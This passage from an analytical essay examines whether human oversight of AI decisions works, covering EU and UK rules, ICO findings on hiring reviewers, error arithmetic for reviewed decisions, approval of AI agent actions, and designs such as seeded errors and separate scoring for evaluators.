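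None of these duties applies yet. Stand-alone systems such as hiring tools originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that some existing systems will have a further grace period.

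The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to give providers practical ways to comply. The law also relaxed a duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

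### The United Kingdom's approach

British law gives organisations more choice about whether to involve a person. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may make significant decisions about people this way, with tighter limits when it uses sensitive information such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes them in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

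The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so an employer can avoid them by having a person take part. Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes a test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, understand how the system works and where it fails, and have the authority to change the outcome. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

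The ICO's consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the guidance as still unfinished. The law firm expects a later code of practice to carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account.

Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do, while the British draft is also about what they did in each case. A reviewer who could reject the system's output but never looked at it would fail the British test. Because the test covers the process and not its results, a reviewer who read every file and still made the decisions less accurate could pass.

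The ICO has found that many employers wrongly believe they have human involvement in hiring decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator reports that most of the employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers focused on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest.

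One case study describes a manager whose software labelled each candidate red, amber or green. She was trained to review all of them, but she only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

This is more likely to be because she hardly read the answers than because of a horn effect, where the red label made reasonable answers look poor to her. A manager with 400 applications and eight hours has 72 seconds for each, and if the scores are any good, that time is best spent on the green candidates. This saves the employer effort but doesn't protect a capable candidate who was wrongly labelled red. The findings can't show how many such candidates there were, because the ICO examined the employers' procedures, not the accuracy of the scores.

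### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that human oversight policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Second, if officials wrongly assume that oversight works, they will feel safe adopting systems they should have rejected, and the companies and policymakers responsible for those systems will face less blame for the harm.

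Johannes Walter, an economist at the research institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is overseeing it. That would be a halo effect of a different kind, in which the presence of a reviewer makes the system's decisions seem more accurate than they are. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a theoretical paper that has not been peer-reviewed, suggests that disclaimers on chatbots leave users formally responsible without making them rely on the chatbot any less. A reviewer's signature could have the same effect if she is too busy to read what she signs.

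Professional experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

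This is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to find discrimination, but weaker evidence that the professionals trusted the AI too much. A bank employee who sees the system reject one woman can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same finances. The employee would need to compare many decisions, or change the applicant's sex and run the system again. The experiment also doesn't show a halo effect, because it didn't vary any other attractive quality of the AI.

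Defenders of oversight can argue that these failures come from poor working conditions, and that people with enough training, authority and time would do better. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override the AI. The ICO's *Human review* guidance recommends manageable caseloads, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior managers. The manager with the red candidates had been trained, so training may achieve little if reviewers don't have enough time.

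Most of the evidence for this reply comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported positive results. The benefits depended on training, on how well the AI fitted into people's work and on whether people's trust in the AI matched its reliability. Strong and colleagues warn against treating 121 out of 140 as a success rate, since the studies measured very different things and many took place in controlled settings.

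The larger problem for oversight is that most of these studies compared clinicians with and without AI. Clinicians did better with AI in 76 of 87 comparisons, but this shows that AI can improve clinicians' work, not that clinicians can improve the AI's, which is an overseer's job. Testing oversight requires comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a human reviewer. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which it was uncommon for a clinician using AI to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. They also found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

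### A thousand reviewed decisions

A calculation shows how reviewers can make an accurate system worse. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that the reviewers behave like the people in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, who followed 92.7% of right advice and 79.8% of wrong advice, and that each override reverses the AI's decision.

The reviewers let about 40 of the 50 wrong decisions through and correct the other 10. They also overturn 7.3% of the 950 right decisions, which creates about 69 new errors. The total is then 109 errors, compared with 50 if they had approved every decision without reading it.

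Review lowers the total only when the AI's error rate is above a certain point:

break-even error rate = share of right decisions overturned ÷ (share of right decisions overturned + share of wrong decisions overturned)

Here that is 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 20.2), or about 27%.

| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 109 |
| 10% | 100 | 145 |
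| 27% | 270 | 269 |
| 40% | 400 | 363 |

These rates come from lay people answering puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so they are not an estimate of how trained reviewers perform at work. The chatbot was also designed to be wrong about half the time. People who work with a system that is usually right may override it less often, which would change both rates. The formula still applies to any reviewers whose two rates have been measured.

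Better reviewers can still add more errors than they correct when the AI is accurate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received payment and feedback followed only 57.7% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 7.8% of the right advice. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 16% of the time. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so reviewers would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and the paid group was only about five times as likely.

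Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. In the original example, reviewers prevent 10 errors and create 69, so the review is worthwhile if an error they prevent would do at least seven times as much harm as one they create. That could be true if the AI's errors are wrongful arrests and the reviewers' errors are missed suspects. It's less likely in hiring, where overturning a correct decision means rejecting the better candidate or accepting a worse one.

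The procedure after an override matters just as much. If an override sends the case to a specialist instead of reversing the outcome, the specialist receives about 79 cases, 10 of which contain an error. That is about one in eight, compared with one in 20 before. If she judges all of these cases correctly, the total number of errors falls from 50 to 40.

In this example, a halo effect can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a friendly interface makes the reviewers half as likely to override the AI, whether it is right or wrong. They now correct only 5 errors but create only 35, so the total falls from 109 to 80. This happens because the reviewers had been creating more errors than they corrected. But the review was supposed to catch the AI's errors, and it now catches half as many. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy might miss this and think its oversight had improved.

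### Approving the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on an LLM, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs, changing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve certain actions first. The user then has to oversee the agent, often with less time and training than a professional reviewer. A mistake may be impossible to undo if the agent has deleted something.

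Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. This doesn't show that they were careless. If one request in 100 is harmful, someone who refuses seven may have refused the harmful one or approved it. To measure overreliance, Anthropic would need to know which requests were harmful.

Another of the company's analyses, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

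The interruptions are evidence against simple complacency, since people who had stopped paying attention would have interrupted less. But experienced users may have given the agent longer and harder tasks, which give more reasons to interrupt. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the figures can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

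A halo effect could arise if an agent's good work on one kind of action made people too ready to approve another kind. Someone impressed by its code might let it change security settings without reading the request. The approval figures don't distinguish this from boredom or from justified trust that carries over between tasks. An experiment could have an agent write good code for some users and mediocre code for others, then ask all of them to approve the same harmful change to security settings. If the users who saw the good code approved the change more often, their trust in the agent's coding would have carried over to its security requests.

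Fewer permission requests may help whatever the cause. Anthropic said in 2025 that restricting the agent to part of the computer had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. Suppose a user saw 100 requests, one of them harmful, and the restriction removes 84 harmless ones. The harmful share rises from 1% to about 6% of the 16 that remain. She has more time to read each one, and careful reading is more likely to find a harmful request. The benefit disappears if the restriction also lets harmful actions through without a request.

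### Evaluators and auditors

Specialists also judge AI systems before the public uses them. Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, and auditors examine whether a company follows its own safety procedures. Strong results on mathematics or programming tests, or a developer's good reputation, could make an evaluator more lenient about a model's safety. Both possibilities are inferences from research on other kinds of judgement, and no published experiment seems to have tested either one on people who evaluate AI.

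The nearest evidence comes from financial auditing. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The Halo Effect in Business Risk Audits*, studied auditors who assessed a client's overall business strategy before they looked at individual accounts. A favourable assessment made them less likely to raise their estimate of risk when changes in an account did not fit what they knew about the business, even though their job was to notice such discrepancies. An evaluator who has just watched a model solve hard problems might similarly dismiss one strange answer on a safety test as a fluke.

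Some leniency may be warranted. A more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and so cause fewer accidents. A developer that has reported its own failures honestly also deserves some trust when it reports on a new model. But greater ability can make a model more dangerous if someone misuses it, and skill at mathematics is poor evidence that a model will refuse to help with an attack. The right amount of leniency depends on how strongly ability is related to each aspect of safety in real models.

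Auditors and evaluators can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to the halo effect. An auditor paid by the developer may want to keep the client, and an evaluator may fear losing access to future models. An experiment could remove these motives by giving evaluators identical records of a model's behaviour on safety tests. Some would first see excellent scores on unrelated tests, some would see poor scores, and some would see no scores, to separate a halo effect from a horn effect. A second version could vary the developer's name in the same way.

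### Ways to organise oversight

Several designs could make oversight more reliable, but they address different problems. If reviewers make an independent first judgement before they see the AI's output, as in some forms of cognitive forcing, the output can't anchor them. Evaluators could similarly decide what result would count as unsafe before they see any scores. But a reviewer who trusts the AI too much can still abandon a correct first judgement, and judging every case from scratch takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could instead hide the AI's output in a random tenth of cases to measure how accurate reviewers are without help, but the British draft guidance would still require meaningful involvement in the other nine tenths.

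The AI Act sets a stricter requirement for independent review when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can do great harm.

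At the error rates from the puzzle experiment, most wrong matches would still get past two reviewers. If the reviewers erred independently, both would accept a wrong match about 64% of the time, compared with 80% for one reviewer. At least one would fail to confirm a correct match about 14% of the time, up from 7%. If the same impressive feature of the system swayed both reviewers, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the share of wrong matches they both accept could stay close to 80%.

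*Separate scoring of each quality* targets the halo effect more directly. One group of evaluators could judge a model's abilities, another its resistance to misuse and another its honesty, without seeing one another's scores, like the essay raters who each marked a single trait. Where possible, the evaluators should also not know the developer's name, since an author's name changed people's choices in the experiment on literary style. The halo effect can return when one person combines the scores into a final decision. Requiring a minimum score on every quality would prevent a high score for programming from making up for a low one for security. This design suits evaluators better than a hiring manager, who makes one decision about each candidate and has little time for it.

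*Seeded errors* test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already do this in baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays and records whether staff notice. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises for AI, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. An organisation would have to remove the false cases before they affected anyone. It would also have to make them resemble the system's real errors, because cases that are too obvious will make reviewers appear better than they are.

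Measuring one person's performance in this way takes time. With 100 seeded errors, the estimated share she catches has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. If she reviews 1,000 cases a month and 1% of them are seeded, reaching 100 will take ten months. Pooling results across a team is quicker, but it can hide a reviewer who approves everything. The tests should also include cases where the AI is known to be right, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting all its output. Seeding may also improve performance, since people who expect errors may look harder.

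Publishing figures on overseers' performance would let outsiders judge whether the oversight works. It would also fit Green's proposed alternative, *institutional oversight*, which the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and its plan would then need democratic review and approval. The figures would be an obvious part of that evaluation.

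The ICO recommends keeping a log of overrides and the reasons for them, which is useful for investigating individual cases but can mislead as a measure of oversight. In the example, a log would show that the reviewers overrode the AI in 79 of 1,000 decisions, which looks like active oversight even though 69 of those overrides were mistakes. A more informative report would give the AI's error rate without review, the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers caught and the share of its right ones that they overturned. Organisations might still choose easy test cases to improve their figures, so an outside body should choose the cases or at least inspect them.
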